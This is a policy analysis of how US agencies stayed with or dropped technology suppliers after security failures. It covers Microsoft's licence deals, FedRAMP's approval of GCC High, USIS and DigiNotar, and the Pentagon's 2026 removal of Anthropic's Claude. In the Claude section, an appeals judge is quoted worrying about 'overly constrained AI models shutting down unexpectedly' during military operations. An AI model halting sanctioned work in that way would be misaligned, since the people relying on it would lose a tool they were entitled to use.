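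A Microsoft vice-president asked for forecasts of which defence customers would go on to pay. According to the former salespeople, all the defence customers that accepted the offer, including every military branch, went on to pay when they renewed in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies upgraded too.

The free year resembles the low first price in Farrell and Klemperer's model, but in the model rivals compete for the first sale. Microsoft added the free upgrades to existing contracts as a "100% discount", so agencies did not hold a new competition for them.

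Microsoft rejected ProPublica's interpretation. Faehl said the company was answering an urgent request from the administration, had no guarantee that agencies would buy the licences, and left them free to use other vendors. In his view, agencies kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Pentagon said it had tested products from several vendors but would not name them. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, denied favouring Microsoft and said that "we knew it worked".

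ProPublica's evidence about Microsoft's intentions is strong, even though most of the former employees were anonymous and Sondhi now works for a competitor. Several people independently described the forecasts, and Microsoft defended forecasting as normal business without denying that the vice-president had asked for them. The evidence that agencies were locked in is weaker, because ProPublica did not describe an agency that wanted to leave after the trial and found it too expensive. Agencies may also have renewed because they were satisfied, and they had some reason to be, since the State Department later detected the Storm-0558 intrusion using a log that came with its G5 licence.

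The offer's legality is also uncertain. Federal rules bar officials from accepting gratuities from companies that want government business. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the free products might have broken this rule but knew of no case that had applied it this way. Microsoft first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust problems. Tim Wu, the adviser Smith had called, said he had no power to approve the deal, and Microsoft then described the call as informal.

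Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, suggested that the government consider restricting free IT services. This seems sensible, but a complete ban would hurt agencies that sometimes need protection before they can finish a purchase. A better rule might allow emergency help but require the agency to keep its existing tools, or hold a competition, before the free period ends.

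### The Pentagon's E5 licences

After the 2023 email breach, Microsoft promised customers better logs without the premium licence. In *Secure Future Initiative actions aligned to CSRB* (2024), it committed to giving customers six months of "appropriate" logs. This partly reversed its earlier practice of charging for them, though the wording leaves unclear which logs are appropriate.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was considering a larger purchase. In May 2024, Axios published a draft memo that would have required every part of the department using Microsoft 365 to upgrade to the E5 licence (called G5 in its government version). The department would have had 12 months to put the full set of E5 tools on its main unclassified network, according to Federal News Network. The aim was to meet a 2027 target for "zero trust", an approach in which systems keep checking users and devices even inside the network.

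Senators Eric Schmitt, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, objected in a letter to Sherman (Schmitt and Wyden 2024). They wrote that the Pentagon was "doubling down on a failed strategy" by increasing its dependence on Microsoft while officials were still dealing with the consequences of the Storm-0558 breach. They thought security should come with the software instead of being a premium feature. They also pointed out that one company would supply most of the department's office software, security tools, cloud services and operating systems, so an adversary might need to breach only that company. They wanted the Pentagon to use more vendors and more open-source software.

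The senators were right about the concentration of risk, but they did not compare the security of Microsoft's tools with that of a mixture of products. Faehl argued for the bundle because a patchwork of products leaves gaps. That can be true, especially when an agency lacks enough skilled staff to connect the products properly. The Pentagon could have tested the argument by comparing a Microsoft-only system with a mixed one, and the senators asked Sherman for the technical justification for its choice.

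It is unclear whether the Pentagon ever signed the memo. By June 2025, it had more than 2 million E5 licences, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO reviewing Microsoft 365 licenses as part of DOGE-related cuts*. The memo can't be the reason for all of them, because the military branches had started paying for the upgrade before it was drafted. Katie Arrington, then the acting chief information officer, said that not everyone in the department needed an E5 licence and that the Pentagon was considering cutting some. The possible cuts were meant to save money, not to change vendors.

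In May 2026, the Pentagon announced a five-year agreement worth about $9.7 billion to buy Microsoft products through Dell. The agreement replaced dozens of separate contracts and also covered the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard. The Pentagon expected to save $422 million a year and said the agreement involved no new funding. If it spends the full $9.7 billion evenly over the five years, it will pay about $1.94 billion a year, so the claimed saving implies that the same products would otherwise have cost about $2.36 billion a year.

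Officials evaluated competing offers, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Targets 'License Sprawl' With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*, but the companies were competing to resell Microsoft products. Minburn Technology Group, a reseller, sued to stop the award, arguing among other things that the government told it only after the decision that products from other vendors were unacceptable (Bloomberg Government's *Dell Lacked Eligibility for $11 Billion Cloud Award, Says Suit* (2026)). Competition between resellers can reduce the price of staying with Microsoft, but it can't show whether another vendor would be better.

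### The 2025 government-wide agreement

GSA's September 2025 agreement with Microsoft offered civilian agencies and the Pentagon a similar bargain. GSA's *OneGov IT* lists the discounts:

| Product or service | Discount |
|---|---|
| G5 licence | 25% |
| Upgrade from G3 to G5 | 70% |
| Azure cloud services | 20% |
| Sentinel and other security monitoring | 50% |
| Entra ID Governance, which manages who can access what | 75% |
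| Fees for moving data out of Azure | 100% |

Microsoft also promised $20 million in support services, including help with putting the offers into effect.

The upgrade discount can affect an agency's choice of vendor even after the discount ends. Suppose a G3 licence costs $100 a year and a G5 licence costs $160, which matches the retail difference ProPublica reported. The upgrade normally costs $60, but with 70% off it costs $18. A rival selling equally good security tools for $40 is cheaper than the upgrade at its normal price, but not at the discounted price. When the discount ends, the agency could save $20 per user per year by switching to the rival, but it would have to install the rival's tools and retrain its staff. If that costs $50 per user, the agency needs two and a half years to recover the cost of switching.

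In practice, an agency may be able to negotiate another discount when the first one ends. The example also leaves out any savings from dropping other products, which would make the upgrade more attractive.

GSA projected savings of up to $3.1 billion in the first year, which now looks far too high. Its savings from all such agreements, with every vendor, had reached just over $1.6 billion by August 2026 (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*). Even if all of that had come from Microsoft, it would be only about half the projection, assuming GSA counted savings the same way.

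The savings figures are also weak evidence that spending fell. A purchase guide from Carahsoft, a reseller, limits the Microsoft offers to "net new purchases". If an agency pays $18 for an upgrade it would not otherwise have bought, its bill rises by $18 despite the $42 discount.

GSA denies that its agreements create lock-in. Agencies can choose their products and must follow the usual competition rules when they order. GSA has also negotiated large discounts with Microsoft's rivals, including an average of 59% off Google's security suite, as well as near-free AI offers from several companies. Microsoft's waiver of fees for moving data out of Azure makes leaving cheaper, although its *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (2025) limits the waiver to certain government contracts. GSA is right that the agreement doesn't force agencies to stay, but a bundle is harder to leave than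 a single product.

Microsoft has since added another tier, the G7 licence, which it put on sale to customers of its main government cloud from October 1, 2026, according to *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1* (Foley, 2026). Agencies had until September 30, 2026, to accept the 2025 offers.

### Whether the failures caused the spending

Federal agencies upgraded to more expensive Microsoft licences after major security failures. The Pentagon had resisted the upgrade because of its price, then started paying for it in 2022 and 2023. The rise in total spending is harder to measure. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that before the 2026 agreement her office had to ask around the department to find out who had which licences and what they cost. The evidence that the failures caused these purchases varies in strength.

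| Purchase or plan | Main reasons given | Evidence that a failure led to it |
|---|---|---|
| G5 upgrades, 2022–23 | Better defences against foreign hackers | Strong |
| Draft E5 memo, 2024 | The zero-trust target for 2027 | Weak |
| Government-wide agreement, 2025 | Lower prices and faster adoption of AI | Little or none |
| Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Lower costs, simpler purchasing and better security | Little or none |

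The evidence for the first row is strong because Microsoft and its critics agree on the main point. Faehl said G5 sales had been slow until SolarWinds gave agencies a "wakeup call", and a former sales leader called the period after the attack a "golden window". SolarWinds was not the only cause, since other attacks also worried the administration. Agencies might have upgraded eventually without it, but they had refused for years, and the White House offer gave them a free trial and people to install the product.

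The breach did not stop the later purchases, but there is little evidence that it caused them. The order of events is much weaker evidence for these than for the earlier ones. The Pentagon may have wanted the E5 tools even if Storm-0558 had never stolen a key. By 2025, officials were mainly interested in AI and lower prices, and agencies already used so much Microsoft software that a large new contract was likely anyway.

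Microsoft's overall growth also makes the comparison harder. Grotto noted that Microsoft's revenue grew 22% in the year after the SolarWinds discovery, the fastest rate since 2018. Most of that revenue comes from customers other than the US government, so federal security spending can't explain most of the growth. Researchers would need to compare agencies that accepted the White House offer with similar agencies that did not, and follow their spending for several years, to measure the offer's effect.

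### Whether Microsoft has become safer

Buying more from Microsoft may have been reasonable if the company had fixed its weaknesses. A repair reaches every customer, and the vendor pays for most of it. In the earlier example, switching to a vendor with half the risk was worth $200 million to the agency but cost $300 million. If the current vendor halves its own risk instead, the agency gets the same benefit without paying to switch.

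Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 to improve its security, and expanded it in May 2024, shortly after the Cyber Safety Review Board's report. By its first progress report, Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme. It also tied part of its executives' pay to security. Alejandro Mayorkas, who had commissioned the Board's review, praised the company for acting on the recommendations (Livesay, 2024, *DHS chief Mayorkas highlights Microsoft cyber commitments following critical CSRB report*).

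Robert Joyce, who sat on the Board, also reported seeing "significant effort" by Microsoft to replace old technology and improve its basic security (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). This praise deserves some weight because Joyce had helped to write a harsh report about the company. But the post is dated April 6, 2024, four days after DHS published the report, and it describes Microsoft's effort without measuring the results, so agencies can't use it to judge whether the later work succeeded.

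In July 2026, Microsoft reported that phishing-resistant logins protected 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations. It had also removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, according to its *Securing our future* (2026). Three of the programme's objectives had reached their targets, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress, according to its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

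These improvements are useful because old applications and weak logins give intruders a way in, and removing them at this scale takes a lot of work. But the figures measure how widely Microsoft has adopted its security controls, and an agency also needs to know how often intruders still get through. If Microsoft had a million combinations of users and devices, the remaining 0.03% would be 300 combinations, any one of which may be enough for an intruder to get in.

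The Russian intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 shows why small gaps matter. The hackers got in by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They later used stolen credentials to target federal agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The intrusion is serious evidence against Microsoft's earlier security but a poor test of the Secure Future Initiative, which had barely begun.

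The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, are a better test because the programme had by then been running for more than a year and a half. Hackers broke into SharePoint servers that customers ran on their own machines, using flaws that Microsoft acknowledged it had only partly fixed in a security update earlier that month. The attacks show that the company could still release an inadequate repair for a product that governments used. They don't show that its work on its cloud had failed, because the cloud version of SharePoint was not affected.

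Another problem that month was a report that Microsoft used engineers in China to work on Pentagon computer systems with little supervision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred those engineers from the department's cloud services and ordered a two-week review, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He kept Microsoft as a supplier, and GSA announced its government-wide agreement less than two months later.

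These incidents don't show whether Microsoft is safer than it was in 2023. A company with so many products would probably have some serious failures even if its security had improved, and hackers have also become more capable. The best test would compare how often similar intrusions succeed at Microsoft and its rivals, adjusted for number of customers and frequency of attacks. No such comparison is public, and the Cyber Safety Review Board is no longer there to make one.

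Even if the repairs worked, buying more from the same vendor could offset the benefit. Suppose Microsoft halves its annual chance of a serious failure from 4% to 2%, but an agency gives it so much more work that the loss from a failure doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion. The expected loss is still $400 million a year, and the agency now has more products to replace if it decides to leave.

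## Penalties, and the suppliers that governments did drop

A large enough penalty would give a vendor a reason to spend more on security without agencies having to switch vendors. After a serious failure, the government can ban the company from new contracts, sue it for fraud, bring a securities case against it, or withhold FedRAMP approval.

### Bans on new contracts

The government can suspend or debar a company, which bars it from new federal contracts for a time. This is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company. If every department uses the company's products, a ban would hurt the departments too.

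A milder option is to deny a company a particular contract without debarring it. Before each award, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, has to find that the winner is "responsible", which includes having a satisfactory record of integrity. A company that can't show this should lose the contract.

Officers may be reluctant to use this power. In January 2014, the Justice Department accused USIS, which did most of the government's background checks for security clearances, of fraud. It alleged that over four and a half years, USIS had passed off at least 665,000 investigations, about 40% of its work, as complete without the required quality reviews. That July, the Department of Homeland Security still gave a USIS subsidiary a contract worth about $210 million for clerical work in immigration offices.

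After a losing bidder complained, GAO's *FCi Federal, Inc* (2014) described how the department had checked the winner. The contracting officer knew about the fraud allegations mainly from the press and had not read the Justice Department's complaint. She recorded her approval on a one-page form. At a hearing, she said she did not believe she could reject a company that had not been debarred, then changed her answer when the department's lawyer asked again.

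GAO upheld the complaint because an officer must reject a bidder unless there is clear evidence that it is responsible. The department later chose the same business, by then under a new owner, and GAO upheld another complaint. Price explains the original choice better than lock-in does, since the subsidiary had bid about $17.5 million less for work that officials rated as equally good.

The Pentagon can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, as it did with the AI company Anthropic in 2026. It did not give Microsoft that designation, and was buying more software from the company.

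### Fraud suits

The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that obtains federal money by deception. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. In 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, the Justice Department announced it would use the law against contractors that knowingly sold deficient security products or misrepresented their security.

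The law covers only what a company does "knowingly", so CrowdStrike's faulty update, which was a mistake, would probably be a poor basis for a suit. Microsoft's uncorrected statement about the crash dump seems a better basis, but prosecutors would still have to connect it to a claim for payment.

ProPublica, which was investigating a Microsoft cloud service for government, reported in 2026 that there was no public sign of a false-claims case against the company over the service. The Justice Department had shown more interest in another cloud provider, Accenture. In December 2025, it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly hiding security weaknesses from assessors. She pleaded not guilty. The department did not charge Accenture, which said it had reported the matter itself.

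USIS did settle under the law, but over the skipped reviews, not a security breach. According to the Justice Department, USIS and its parent company gave up at least $30 million that the companies said the government owed them. The rival bidder had estimated the possible damages at more than $1 billion. The companies had filed for bankruptcy in February 2015, so the government probably could not have collected nearly that much.

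### The securities case against SolarWinds

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of misleading investors about the company's security before the attack and about the attack itself.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on July 18, 2024. According to *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024), he found that the company's press releases were too vague for investors to rely on and that its stock-market filings had described the risks adequately. SolarWinds had also disclosed the attack two days after learning of it, when it still knew little. CyberScoop quotes the judge as saying that the claims about this disclosure relied on "hindsight and speculation".

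The SEC had also argued that weak cybersecurity violated a law on internal accounting controls. The judge rejected this because the law covers financial accounting. He wrote that the SEC's reading would let it regulate the padlocks on storage sheds. Downes and colleagues work at a law firm that had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds on this point, but their summary quotes the ruling at length.

The judge let only one claim go ahead, which concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. In it, the company said that it strictly limited employees' access to its network and enforced a password policy. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave out administrator access freely and that one server's password was "solarwinds123". SolarWinds argued unsuccessfully that the statement was for customers, not investors.

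No court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), but on November 20 the SEC dropped the case permanently. The only reason the SEC gave in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) was that it acted "in the exercise of its discretion". The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit* reports that SolarWinds called the outcome a "welcome vindication", which somewhat overstates the result, given the claim that had survived.

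Investors acted much faster. SolarWinds's share price fell more than 16% on the day it announced the attack and another 8% the next day. Even if the SEC had won, that alone would not have stopped any agency from buying Orion.

### How FedRAMP approved GCC High

FedRAMP could have withheld approval from GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office cloud for sensitive government data. It took almost five years to decide. ProPublica reconstructed the dispute from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors.

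The Justice Department authorised GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. Reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the service encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult to do for every part of GCC High, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online. After months, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where encryption and decryption took place. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail.

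The 2023 email breach briefly made FedRAMP tougher. The intruders had got into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already approved. After a call with the White House, Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, believed it would support him if he stood firm. Conrad ended the review that October, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval.

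A Justice Department official told ProPublica that John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, had asked the department, a Microsoft customer, to "throw around our weight". At a meeting in December 2023, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work. Rogers had authorised GCC High in 2020, so without FedRAMP's approval she would have been more open to blame if hackers broke into it. By then the department could not easily stop using GCC High.

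FedRAMP restarted its review of GCC High in 2024 under a new director, Pete Waterman. The new team finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, and found fundamental problems, including in how quickly Microsoft fixed security flaws. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The reason, according to a summary of the team's findings, was that refusing "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H".

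FedRAMP's reviewers gave the cost of removing GCC High as a reason for approving it, which is unusually direct evidence of lock-in. Agencies were allowed to use the product during the review, so each year of delay made refusal more expensive. Microsoft therefore had little to lose by answering slowly, whether or not it did so on purpose. Lock-in was not the only reason for the approval, since ProPublica also reported that FedRAMP lacked the resources to continue the review.

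Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and had met the conditions of its approval. Bergin said that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that checking the product was the job of the outside assessors FedRAMP accredits. But FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, which weakens the complaint about standards. The assessors are also hard to rely on because the vendor pays them. A former reviewer said that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get enough information from Microsoft. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully check. Because the documentation was poor, the reviewers could not tell whether GCC High was secure, but that doesn't prove it was insecure.

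GSA, which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". If so, agencies can't expect FedRAMP to withdraw approval from a product because it is unsafe. FedRAMP also has only about two dozen staff and a $10 million budget, so it would struggle to challenge a large vendor.

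Officials may have had another reason to avoid confronting Microsoft. In KUOW's *If Microsoft has a security breach, are government agencies at risk?*, Eric Geller, who reported on the government's dependence on the company for WIRED in April 2024, said Microsoft had "just a ton of data about what's happening on government networks" and controlled employees' accounts and access. Officials who need this data to detect attacks have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. But the Cyber Safety Review Board, most of whose reviewers were federal officials, harshly criticised Microsoft in April 2024, so dependence did not stop all officials from speaking out. Microsoft responded to KUOW by describing its Secure Future Initiative.

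### Why the famous cases can't give a rate

SolarWinds, Microsoft and CrowdStrike are well-known examples partly because agencies kept using them, so they can't show how often governments drop a vendor after a failure. Even if agencies dropped 40% of suppliers that had a serious breach, there would be about a 22% chance that they had kept all three suppliers in a random sample of three. These three weren't chosen at random, and they are large companies, which are probably harder to drop than small ones.

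To estimate how often governments drop suppliers after a breach, researchers would first have to list the suppliers that had breaches, and only then look at what happened to their contracts. They would have to compare later awards with those of similar suppliers that had no breach, and trace sales through resellers. A few cases in which governments dropped a supplier can't replace such a study, but they can show that doing so is possible and what made it easier.

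### USIS and KeyPoint

The background check contractor USIS lost its main government work within eight weeks of a breach. On August 6, 2014, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which ran most federal background checks, ordered the company to stop work after hackers got into USIS's network. The attack compromised the files of 25,000 Homeland Security workers, according to WAMC's *Government to Drop Background Check Firm USIS* (2014). On September 9, OPM said it would not renew the company's contracts, which ended that month. It gave the work to other contractors and its own investigators, as Government Executive's *OPM Terminates Controversial Background Check Contractor* (2014) reports.

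USIS was already facing the fraud suit when the breach happened, and members of Congress had criticised it for paying bonuses in the meantime. It had also vetted Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets from the National Security Agency, and the gunman who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard.

OPM kept using another contractor, KeyPoint, after disclosing in December 2014 that a breach there might have exposed the files of more than 40,000 federal workers. OPM said that KeyPoint had worked closely with it on new security controls and that there was "no conclusive evidence" of stolen data, according to Star Tribune's *Computer breach hits KeyPoint Government Solutions; more than 40,000 federal workers affected*. By contrast, OPM and USIS were still arguing over how much USIS should upgrade its security when OPM stopped USIS's work, according to Associated Press' *Files of more than 40,000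 federal workers breached* (2014).

The following June, KeyPoint's chief executive confirmed that hackers had used one of its employees' logins to get into OPM's own networks. Members of Congress asked whether OPM should drop the company. OPM's inspector general, Patrick McFarland, saw "no reason that we should", as Nextgov's *OPM contractors in the crosshairs* (2015) reports. KeyPoint was one of four companies that received new contracts in September 2016, according to OPM (2016).

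This is a better comparison than one between USIS and Microsoft because the agency and the service were the same. It suggests that a breach alone was not enough to make OPM drop a supplier. The fraud allegations and the argument over upgrades may explain the difference, but so may a shortage of alternatives. OPM had just lost its largest contractor and would have found it much harder to lose another. Two of the four companies doing the work in 2016 were new to it, so OPM did eventually reduce its dependence on the others.

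Dropping USIS contributed to a large backlog of background checks. The number of unfinished checks rose from 190,000 in August 2014 to more than 709,000 in September 2017, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017). FEDweek attributes much of the increase to the loss of the contractor and to the breach of OPM's own systems. GAO recorded a significant reduction by July 2019, almost five years after OPM dropped USIS.

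### DigiNotar, Ivanti and Kaspersky

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that sold certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Hackers broke into its servers in June 2011 and issued false certificates. DigiNotar cancelled some of them but kept the breach secret. Someone in Iran then noticed a warning while logging in to Gmail, and it emerged that hackers had probably intercepted the messages of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. The Dutch government stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates on September 2, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011).

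The next day, a director acting for the Dutch state took over DigiNotar's operations, according to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach. The company went bankrupt that month. The government could not replace every certificate at once. It suggested leniency for people who could not file their taxes on time as a result, according to a summary by the security analyst Swa Frantzen.

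The government had little choice, though. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft, Mozilla and Google removed DigiNotar from their products' lists of trusted certificate companies. After that, visitors to a government website that kept its DigiNotar certificate would have seen a security warning.

The American order on Ivanti devices, which let employees connect to office networks remotely, is a weaker counterexample. At the end of January 2024, CISA gave civilian agencies about two days to disconnect the devices because hackers were exploiting flaws in them. But agencies could reconnect them after resetting, rebuilding and updating them, much as they could return to Orion under Emergency Directive 21-01.

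In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Officials feared that the Russian government could exploit the company, so the case is weak evidence about domestic suppliers.

### What made a supplier easier to drop

| Supplier and outcome | Substitutes at hand | Systems to change | Was trust the whole product? | Who bore the cost of leaving, or would have? |
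|---|---|---|---|---|
| USIS: dropped | Other contractors and federal staff, but too few | Hardly any; OPM reassigned the cases | Largely | Mostly agencies and people waiting for clearances |
| DigiNotar: dropped | Other certificate companies | Government websites and online services | Yes | Dutch public bodies and their users |
| Ivanti: disconnected, then allowed back | Rival remote-access products | Devices at the edge of each network | No | Each agency |
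| SolarWinds: disconnected, then allowed back | Rival monitoring products | Monitoring servers and their connections | No | Each agency |
| Microsoft: kept | Google for office software, but few for the whole bundle | Email, documents and logins across departments | No | Each agency |
| CrowdStrike: kept | Several rivals | Every protected computer | No | Each agency |

The availability of substitutes did not determine whether governments dropped a supplier. Agencies could have bought another monitoring product instead of Orion, while OPM dropped USIS without enough investigators to replace it. Substitutes matter more in Microsoft's case, because government office software is "effectively a monoculture", according to Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*.

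The number of systems a government would have to change fits its decisions to keep or drop suppliers somewhat better. OPM could stop sending cases to USIS without removing software from any computers. But the Dutch government dropped DigiNotar even though it had to replace certificates on many systems.

The dropped suppliers differ from the others most clearly in how much the value of their products depended on trust. A certificate from a company that nobody trusts is worthless, and so is a background check that may have skipped its final review. In the earlier rule for leaving, *V* (the value of the capability the customer loses) therefore falls to almost nothing. By contrast, Orion could still monitor a network after the attack, and Exchange could still deliver email.

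Microsoft's login tokens, like DigiNotar's certificates, are used to prove identity. Browser makers, including Microsoft, were able to stop trusting DigiNotar without its consent. But Microsoft's own software checks the tokens for Exchange Online, so no outside company could do the same to Microsoft in 2023.

Officials may also be more willing to drop a supplier when somebody else bears the disruption. OPM decided to drop USIS, but other agencies and their job applicants did much of the waiting that followed. An agency that dropped Microsoft would bear the disruption itself. Both examples fit this explanation, but six cases are too few to separate it from the others.

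## Removing Claude from the Pentagon in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its systems because of a dispute over how the military could use it, not because of evidence that it was unsafe. Anthropic insisted on limiting Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused.

The case still helps in judging how hard it would be to drop an unsafe model, because much of the work would be the same. Officials would have to find every use of the model, get a replacement approved and move people over to it. The dates of the order, the deadlines and the announced end of use are public, so researchers can measure how long the removal took.

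### The dispute over permitted uses

Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic met the department's security requirements in late 2024, working with the defence software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In March 2026 it was still the only company with models there, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that the Pentagon mainly used Claude to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them. Claude also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyses classified data and helps the military choose and rank targets.

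In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent that acts by itself. Claude sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places, and it could not send commands to weapons.

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Its officials argued that the law already prohibited the two uses that worried Anthropic, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that allowing those uses would be "contrary to American values". The company's supporters could also point to a gap in the law. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explained that existing surveillance law does not account for AI, and that the Pentagon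 can already collect records such as social media posts and concealed carry permits. AI could make those records much more powerful when combined.

If the two uses really were illegal, the limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon. The argument was therefore probably as much about who would decide doubtful cases as about the uses themselves. The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fits this reading. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, but after its staff and the public objected, it added surveillance guardrails like those Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon kept OpenAI as a supplier anyway.

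Pentagon officials used the language of a security failure. In a March 6 memo, Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, called Anthropic's AI an "unacceptable supply chain risk" and warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with possibly catastrophic results for troops. But the Pentagon did not treat the model as an immediate danger. It allowed six more months of use, and the military was relying on Claude in a war at the time. Davies left out the phrase about an unacceptable risk in a nearly identical memo on April 2.

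The government's best argument was about reliability. Some defence officials thought Anthropic's position showed that the company might not be there when the military needed it, which Anthropic denied. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for an appeals court majority in September, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Commanders do need to know that a tool will work, but officials who suspected misalignment would usually worry that a model had too few restraints rather than too many.

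The courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company, and she permanently blocked the measures. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. The request was undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

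The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that officials had hardly used before. Seventeen former national security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, supported a rehearing. They called the Pentagon's reasons a pretext because it had announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification, according to Vincent (2026) in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*.

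Lin's ruling did not stop the removal. A week later, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### From the order to the exit

On February 27, President Trump told the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order came about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for the company to back down, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Soon after the deadline passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that he gave the company six months to hand its work over to another provider. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on March 5, and Toropin (2026) called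 the move unprecedented.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban, with six months to leave | 0 |
| March 6 | First Davies memo allows 180 days, to September 2 | 7 |
| April 2 | Second Davies memo allows 180 days, to September 29 | 34 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | 83 |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies its contractors | 132 |
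| August 27 | Hegseth's original six months run out | 181 |
| September 10 | A senior official estimates that about 90% of classified work has moved | 195 |
| September 29 | Final department-wide deadline | 214 |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

Each of Davies's memos gave the department 180 days from the memo's own date, so the second memo extended the deadline by 33 days before the first one had passed. The later deadline became public only in July, when Breaking Defense published *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

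Each level of the military then took time to write its own instructions. The Air Force took seven weeks after the second memo to issue an order of less than a page. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice seven weeks after that. The laboratory wanted them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, which left four weeks for paperwork and contract changes before the department's deadline. Some contractors had heard earlier. For any that had not, 98 of the 180 days had passed and 54 days remained until the September 1 removal date.

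On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave reporters the only public progress figure. "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," he said, and he expected to finish by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It is unclear whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. At the average pace since February, the last 10% would have taken about 22 more days, until October 2. That is close to the date Michael expected, although the last systems in a migration are often the hardest to move.

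The Pentagon said in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report that relays the BBC's October 5 story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, but October 5 was 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline. The last use may have ended some days before the announcement, so 220 days is an upper estimate if the Pentagon's statement is accurate.

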